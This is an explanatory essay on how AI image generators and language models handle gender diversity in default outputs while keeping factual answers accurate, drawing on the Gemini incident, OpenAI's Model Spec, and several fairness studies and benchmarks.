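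In the Gemini case, users asked for a scene from the past and got one that could not have happened. The worry about false progress is that someone will treat pictures as information about an entire profession. Both problems arise when people rely on an output for a fact, so developers should not vary the people shown in those cases.

Honesty should limit correction most clearly when someone asks a direct question. If a student asks what share of American mechanical engineers are women, the system should give the 2025 figure, 11.2%, even if a higher number might encourage her. Likewise, if it has just given her a picture of five female and five male mechanical engineers and she asks whether the picture is realistic, it should tell her that women make up a much smaller share of the profession.

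A user who requests a historical scene is also asking for the facts, as far as anyone knows them. Records may identify everyone who signed a treaty but give only a rough idea of who was in a crowd, so the system has more freedom in depicting the crowd. A user who wants something unhistorical, such as a play in which women play all the generals, can ask for it, and nobody is deceived.

This limit applies to mirroring too. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a British veterinary conference in 1960. The real share of women was 5%. Pictures that match today's workforce would show more than half women, which is about as wrong as showing equal numbers. A developer who relies on current labor statistics therefore has to notice dates as carefully as one who diversifies.

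Some requests fall between one for a historical scene and one for an engineer with no stated place or time. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need to reflect the ethnicities typical of each city. A request for "a team of ten mechanical engineers in Ohio today" is similar because it specifies a real place and time. A team with equal numbers of men and women would be rare but could exist, so a single image of one would not be false in the way that Gemini's images of soldiers were. But a system that drew every Ohio team this way would give users an unrealistic impression of the place.

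A user may also ask for a representative sample, such as "show me who works in this field", and the pictures should then roughly match the workforce. If the system can produce only four pictures, it cannot show 11.2% accurately, so it would do better to add the figure in text than to rely on the pictures alone.

Matching the real statistics is most important when a decision depends on them. Suppose a company needs to buy protective clothing for 1,000 mechanical engineers it has not yet hired, and asks a language model for 1,000 typical worker profiles. If the share of women matches the national one, about 112 of the profiles will be women. If the model gives men and women equal numbers, 500 will be, and the company may order 388 too many sets in women's sizes. The profiles are invented, like the people in a default picture, but the company uses them as data.

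Users may not say what the output is for. "Write profiles of 20 engineers" could be for a novel or a staffing plan, and a varied cast would suit the novel but distort the plan. For a large batch of profiles, the system can ask what they are for or state which proportions it used.

None of these limits determines what to show in a picture on a careers poster or next to an article about bridges, because nobody relies on those pictures for facts.

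### Google, OpenAI and the US government

In Google's 2024 explanation, Raghavan wanted a range of people for general requests and accuracy for specific ones, but he didn't specify the proportions. Ten engineers would include a range of people whether one or five were women. His position is a reason not to always draw the majority gender. It also fits poorly with strictly mirroring occupational statistics in small sets, since most sets of four pictures of mechanical engineers would then show only men.

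OpenAI has published more detailed rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by who can override them. Only OpenAI can set rules at the "system" level, and neither users nor outside developers can override them. A user's request can override a "guideline", and sometimes the context alone can. For example, a user who asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

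These levels can help explain what went wrong with Gemini, although it is a Google product. If "show a range of people" were a guideline, a request for German soldiers in 1943 would implicitly override it, but if it were a system-level rule, the user could not override it even by asking. A developer who wants to diversify default pictures and keep historical ones accurate therefore has good reason to make the instruction a guideline.

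The ranking determines who can change a default, but not how many women a default set should show. OpenAI says only that defaults should be helpful in many cases and that it wants to avoid being paternalistic. Its summary of its truth-seeking principle also lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda", which would seem to count against showing equal numbers in order to change who becomes an engineer. It counts less against variety that a company offers because its users want it, which was Google's stated reason.

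OpenAI also promises to be open with users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products about the important rules behind its models' behavior. A hidden instruction that adds "diverse" to users' requests would be hard to reconcile with that promise if it counts as an important rule. The company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how its models behave.

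OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update in August 2026 clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for people misled by pictures. For example, a user who has seen many gender-balanced pictures of engineers might ask for a speech that begins "Now that half of all engineers are women". A system that wrote the speech without comment would help spread a mistake that its own pictures may have encouraged.

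US federal purchasing rules also don't settle what an image generator should show by default for ordinary requests, because the truth-seeking principle in the July 2025 executive order covers only factual requests. For value judgments, the order relies mainly on transparency. OpenAI's guidelines let users change a default whether or not they know why the company chose it. A generator could meet both conditions by disclosing its default and letting users override it, whether its pictures of mechanical engineers showed 11% women or 50%.

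## How can a system vary its defaults and keep its factual answers accurate?

A system has to work out what each request is for before it can decide whether to vary the people in its answer. For example, one request about nurses may need an exact figure, while another may let the system choose what kind of person to describe.

### Six requests about nurses

If a user asks what share of American registered nurses are women, a good answer is "87.3% in 2025", even if the developer hopes to attract more men to nursing.

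A user who asks for a representative sample of 100 American nurses should get 87 women and 13 men. The system should fix these numbers in advance. If it chose each nurse's gender independently, about one sample in 20 would contain fewer than 81 women or more than 93. Other traits may also have to match, since a hospital that plans to use the sample for staffing needs realistic ages and specialties.

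If a user asks for a picture of a nurse for a leaflet about flu vaccines, the system can draw a man or a woman, since one picture doesn't represent the whole profession. Across many users, though, it should sometimes draw men instead of always drawing women.

A story, too, lets the system choose a nurse's gender, but once it has called the nurse "he", it has to stay consistent. It should also vary the characters' personalities, since stories can stereotype nurses however many of them are men.

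Suppose a mother writes that her 14-year-old son likes biology and looking after people, and asks which careers might suit him. The system should suggest nursing as readily as it would for a daughter, because the 87.3% figure describes today's nurses and is very weak evidence about this boy. If the son asks what the job is like for men, the system should tell him that most of his colleagues would be women. It could add that employers favored women for mostly female jobs in some Swedish hiring experiments. Leaving this out to encourage him would be dishonest.

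Who should appear in a historical scene depends on its date. The US Army Nurse Corps did not admit men until 1955, so a picture of its officers in 1944 should show only women. Using the 2025 share of men or an even split would wrongly add male nurses, although male doctors and medics could appear in the background.

### Rewriting the request

The simplest way to vary defaults is to leave the image generator unchanged and edit the user's request before it reaches the generator. If the request mentions a person without specifying gender, the system adds a word, so that "a nurse" becomes "a male nurse" some of the time.

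OpenAI made an early change of this kind in July 2022, when DALL·E 2 began to show a wider range of people for requests such as "firefighter". Users investigated by asking for a person holding a sign, and the word "black" or "female" appeared on some of the signs. Apparently the system had added those words to the end of the request, and the generator put them on the sign because it could not distinguish them from the user's words.

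A more serious problem is adding variety to a scene whose participants are known, as Gemini did with its German soldiers. A rule that checks only for gendered words would find none in "officers of the US Army Nurse Corps in 1944" and would wrongly add men, so the system has to check the facts about the scene first.

### Declaring a target

Adding words at random also leaves the intended proportions unclear. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose that the system state its target first. It works in four steps:

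1. The user chooses a goal, such as equal shares or the actual shares in the United States.
2. If the goal depends on real figures, a language model looks them up and records its sources and its confidence.
3. The system writes a separate request for each group and divides the pictures among them according to the target.
4. Afterwards, anyone can compare the pictures with the target.

The measure of mismatch is the sum of the squared differences between each group's actual share and its target share. If the target for nurses is 87.3% women and all the pictures show women, the mismatch is (1 − 0.873)² + (0 − 0.127)² ≈ 0.032.

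Nizam and Davis tested the method with 36 requests on four older image generators, and the pictures shifted towards the targets. They mainly measured skin tone, so the results are weaker evidence about gender. The language model can also retrieve a wrong or outdated figure, and its confidence score does not prevent that. Listing the sources at least lets a person check the figure.

When the language model finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares unless the user has chosen something else. If this rule were applied to gender, the system could show equal numbers of male and female nuclear engineers merely because BLS publishes no gender percentage for that occupation. The developer would have chosen an even split without giving a reason.

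Rounding causes another problem. For each group, the system multiplies the target share by the number of pictures and rounds to the nearest whole number. In a set of four mechanical engineers, the target for women is 0.112 × 4 = 0.448, which rounds to zero. Every such set would show only men, even though the declared target is accurate. For nurses, the target for men is 0.127 × 4 = 0.508, which rounds to one, so men would make up 25% of the pictures, about twice their real share. A developer can avoid both errors by carrying the remainder from one set to the next.

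### Asking for diversity without giving a number

Many users and developers simply ask for "diverse" people. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested such instructions on five image generators. For each occupation, they made ten pictures with a plain request and ten with explicit diversity instructions, and annotators recorded the apparent gender. The table shows the share of women before and after the instructions were added:

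| Image generator | Nurses | Software engineers | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 30% → 29% | 60% → 100% | 70% → 100% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 100% → 40% | 0% → 90% | 50% → 90% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 100% → 100% | 0% → 43% | 56% → 33% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 100% → 100% | 0% → 30% | 0% → 60% |
| Grok-2 Image | 100% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |

In three of the generators, the instructions produced no male nurses. Grok went from showing no female software engineers to showing no male ones, so its results were just as uniform as before. Most of the generators apparently responded to "diverse" by adding women, which doesn't add variety to an occupation where men are the missing group. Only Imagen added male nurses, and it added so many that they became the majority.

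With ten pictures per result, the exact percentages are unreliable. A generator that mirrored the American workforce would draw ten female nurses out of ten about a quarter of the time. But four of the five generators drew only female nurses with the plain request, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time if all four mirrored the workforce.

### Changing the training

Developers can also change defaults by training the model further. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed one small language model, OLMo 3, through further training. Its makers published the original model and a copy after each later stage, which trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that a computer can check.

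The researchers had each version write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, 9,600 stories in all. A second model then judged whether each worker was a man or a woman. After the first stage of further training, the odds of a woman (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times those of the original model. They were 2.77 times the original after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third.

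The effect of that last multiplier depends on where an occupation starts:

| Women in the original model's stories | Women after the odds rise 3.14 times |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 87.3% | 95.6% |

The starting shares are invented except for nursing, which uses the real workforce share. Like the researchers' statistical model, the calculation applies the same multiplier to every job. It shows that a general shift towards women makes a mostly male job look more balanced but makes nursing look even more female. Differences between occupations also persisted in the experiment. The language model still rarely portrayed carpenters as women, and it overrepresented women relative to their workforce share in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

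Gadhia and colleagues could not find the cause in the example answers used for the first stage. Those answers used words for women only 7.7% more often than words for men, and most mentions of the chosen occupations referred to men. A developer therefore cannot predict a model's defaults by counting words in its training data, and has to test the model after every stage.

Training can instead target the kind of unfairness that matters for career advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, collected about 2,500 pairs of requests that differ only in gender or race. They labeled each pair according to whether the difference should affect the answer. For a pair where it should not, such as the same question about a son and a daughter, one of their methods works like this:

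1. The model writes several answers to each request.
2. A fixed set of rules rewrites the answers about the son so that they refer to a daughter.
3. A scoring model rates both sets as answers to the question about the daughter, so that its own reaction to the word "son" cannot affect the comparison.
4. The same comparison takes place in the other direction.
5. Training pushes the average scores of the two sets closer together.

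Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups without lowering the general quality of the answers, and that the models still adapted when gender or race was relevant. But answers with the same score can still give different advice. The scoring model might rate both answers as excellent even if one suggested nursing to the daughter and the other suggested engineering to the son, so a developer also has to compare which jobs the answers recommend.

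### How removing a bias can remove a fact

Some methods try to erase the link between gender and occupation inside the model. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Suppose *g* is the direction in which the vectors for "she" and "he" differ, scaled to length one. For an occupation with vector *v*, a developer can remove the part that points along *g*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*

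If the gender component *v* · *g* is 0.8 for "nurse" and −0.7 for "mechanic" (invented numbers), the edit sets it to zero for both. This removes one source of the model's tendency to write "she" after "nurse". But if the model also used this component to answer whether more women work as nurses or as mechanics, the edit removes information needed for that answer. Real models store information in many places, so some of the knowledge and some of the bias may remain after the edit.

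Nizam and Davis mention "unintended forgetting" as a risk of changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but they don't measure it. The clearest measurements of a similar loss come from telling a model to be unbiased, which is a milder intervention.

### Testing for difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for treating all groups the same. A model could do well on such tests by ignoring gender even when someone asks about it. The researchers built a test of 16,000 multiple-choice questions to check whether models recognize differences that matter.

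Half of the test is factual, including a set of questions that use BLS data from 2017 to 2020 and ask which of two groups, if either, is overrepresented in an occupation. The other half concerns values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. The researchers state the value they used to decide the correct answer, and people who reject that value can leave those questions out. A low score on this half may show disagreement with the researchers rather than ignorance.

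In each set, the right answer names a group for 1,000 questions and says "neither" or "both" for the other 1,000. This allows two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model names the right group.
- Contextual awareness is *A*/(*A* + *F*), where *A* is the number of those correct answers and *F* is the number of times the model names a group when it should not.

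Suppose a model names the right group 800 times and wrongly names a group 200 times. It scores 0.80 on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. If it instead wrongly names a group all 1,000 times it could, its difference awareness is still 0.80, but its contextual awareness falls to 800/1,800 = 0.44.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers also gave three of the larger models instructions such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell much more on questions about values, but some factual answers changed too. With the instructions, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could say that neither gender was.

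A hidden instruction meant to produce more male nurses in stories could therefore also make a chatbot deny that most nurses are women. Asking models to pay more attention to group differences raised their difference awareness on the value questions, but they also began to treat groups differently where they should not. Training does not always create this trade-off. In the five models that Wang and colleagues could compare before and after instruction tuning, both scores improved.

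The evidence on newer models is incomplete. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3 on the occupation facts. Across 22 ways of asking, its difference awareness was between 0.75 and 0.81 and its contextual awareness between 0.40 and 0.43. These scores are close to those of the example model that always names a group, so Qwen3 apparently reported an imbalance in almost every occupation. It might answer that one gender dominates photography, which is almost evenly split.

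Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models fall back on equal treatment because they have to make two decisions at once. The researchers first asked each model whether group differences mattered in the situation, then asked for an answer. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other ways of prompting. A similar first step could help a system tell a request for a historical scene from one for a leaflet. But Zhang and colleagues left out the factual questions, so they did not test whether the method keeps factual answers accurate. Correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

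None of these scores measures the pictures or stories a system produces by default. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out requests that don't specify whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be, so a developer still has to decide what "draw a nurse" should produce.

### Facts about groups and choices between individuals

*Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests both goals with the same 19 American statistics, on subjects such as income, crime and life expectancy. For each statistic, a factual question asks which gender or race has the highest or lowest value. A matching question describes four invented people and asks, for example, which is most likely to have shoplifted. The descriptions give only name, age, gender and race, so a fair model should choose at random.

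Six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, correctly answered 84–97% of the factual questions about gender but only 40–55% of those about race, where guessing would give 25%. All six scored between 96 and 99 out of 100 for fairness on the questions about individuals.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and variety conflict. If a model gives the correct answer with frequency *a* and there are *k* possible answers, its answers are most varied when the errors are spread evenly over the other options. The highest possible variety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then:

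−[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 for variety, and one that is always right scores 0. But this limit applies only when the same answers must be both accurate and varied. It therefore does not rule out a system that gives the exact share of female nurses and also draws some nurses as men. GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions about gender correctly and scored 98 for gender fairness on the questions about individuals.

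Factual questions and questions about individuals can still affect each other. When Huang and colleagues put the true statistic before a question about individuals, the models chose someone of the gender with the highest value in that statistic 66–70% of the time, instead of 50%. A boy who asks how many nurses are men and then asks for career advice might get worse advice because the correct figure is still in the conversation.

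The fairness score gives full marks to a model that answers "male" to every question, because such a model gives the same answer to questions about the highest and lowest values. An image generator that never drew a woman could therefore get a perfect score. The factual test is also poorly suited to images. Four image generators scored 49–58% on gender, about the same as guessing, but they were asked for a portrait of someone "representing" a statistic, and such a portrait need not make any claim about a group.

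### A test that a developer could run

A developer could check both goals before changing a system's defaults:

1. Choose mostly male, mostly female and balanced occupations. For each, write down the current statistic with its year and country, and the intended default share.
2. Ask factual questions about all of them, including some where the right answer is "neither". Repeat the questions with the new defaults in place, and count every answer that changes from right to wrong.
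3. Generate single pictures and stories with gender left open, and compare them with the intended share. To measure a share near 87% to within five percentage points, the developer needs about 170 outputs. Near 50%, it takes about 385. Ten outputs leave a margin of about 20 points.
4. Ask for representative samples of different sizes, and check that rounding has not removed the smaller group.
5. Ask for career advice with only the child's gender changed, and compare the recommended jobs. Repeat this after the system has stated the employment figures.
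6. Ask for dated scenes that do not mention gender, such as the Army nurses of 1944, and check them against historical records.
7. Show the system a varied set of its own pictures and ask whether the set is realistic.

The developer should report each result separately, since a better mix of pictures could offset a false answer about nurses in an average. If factual answers get worse, the developer should fix the problem before releasing the new defaults, for example by applying the diversity instruction only to requests that leave gender open. The developer has to repeat the whole test after every update to the model or its hidden instructions.
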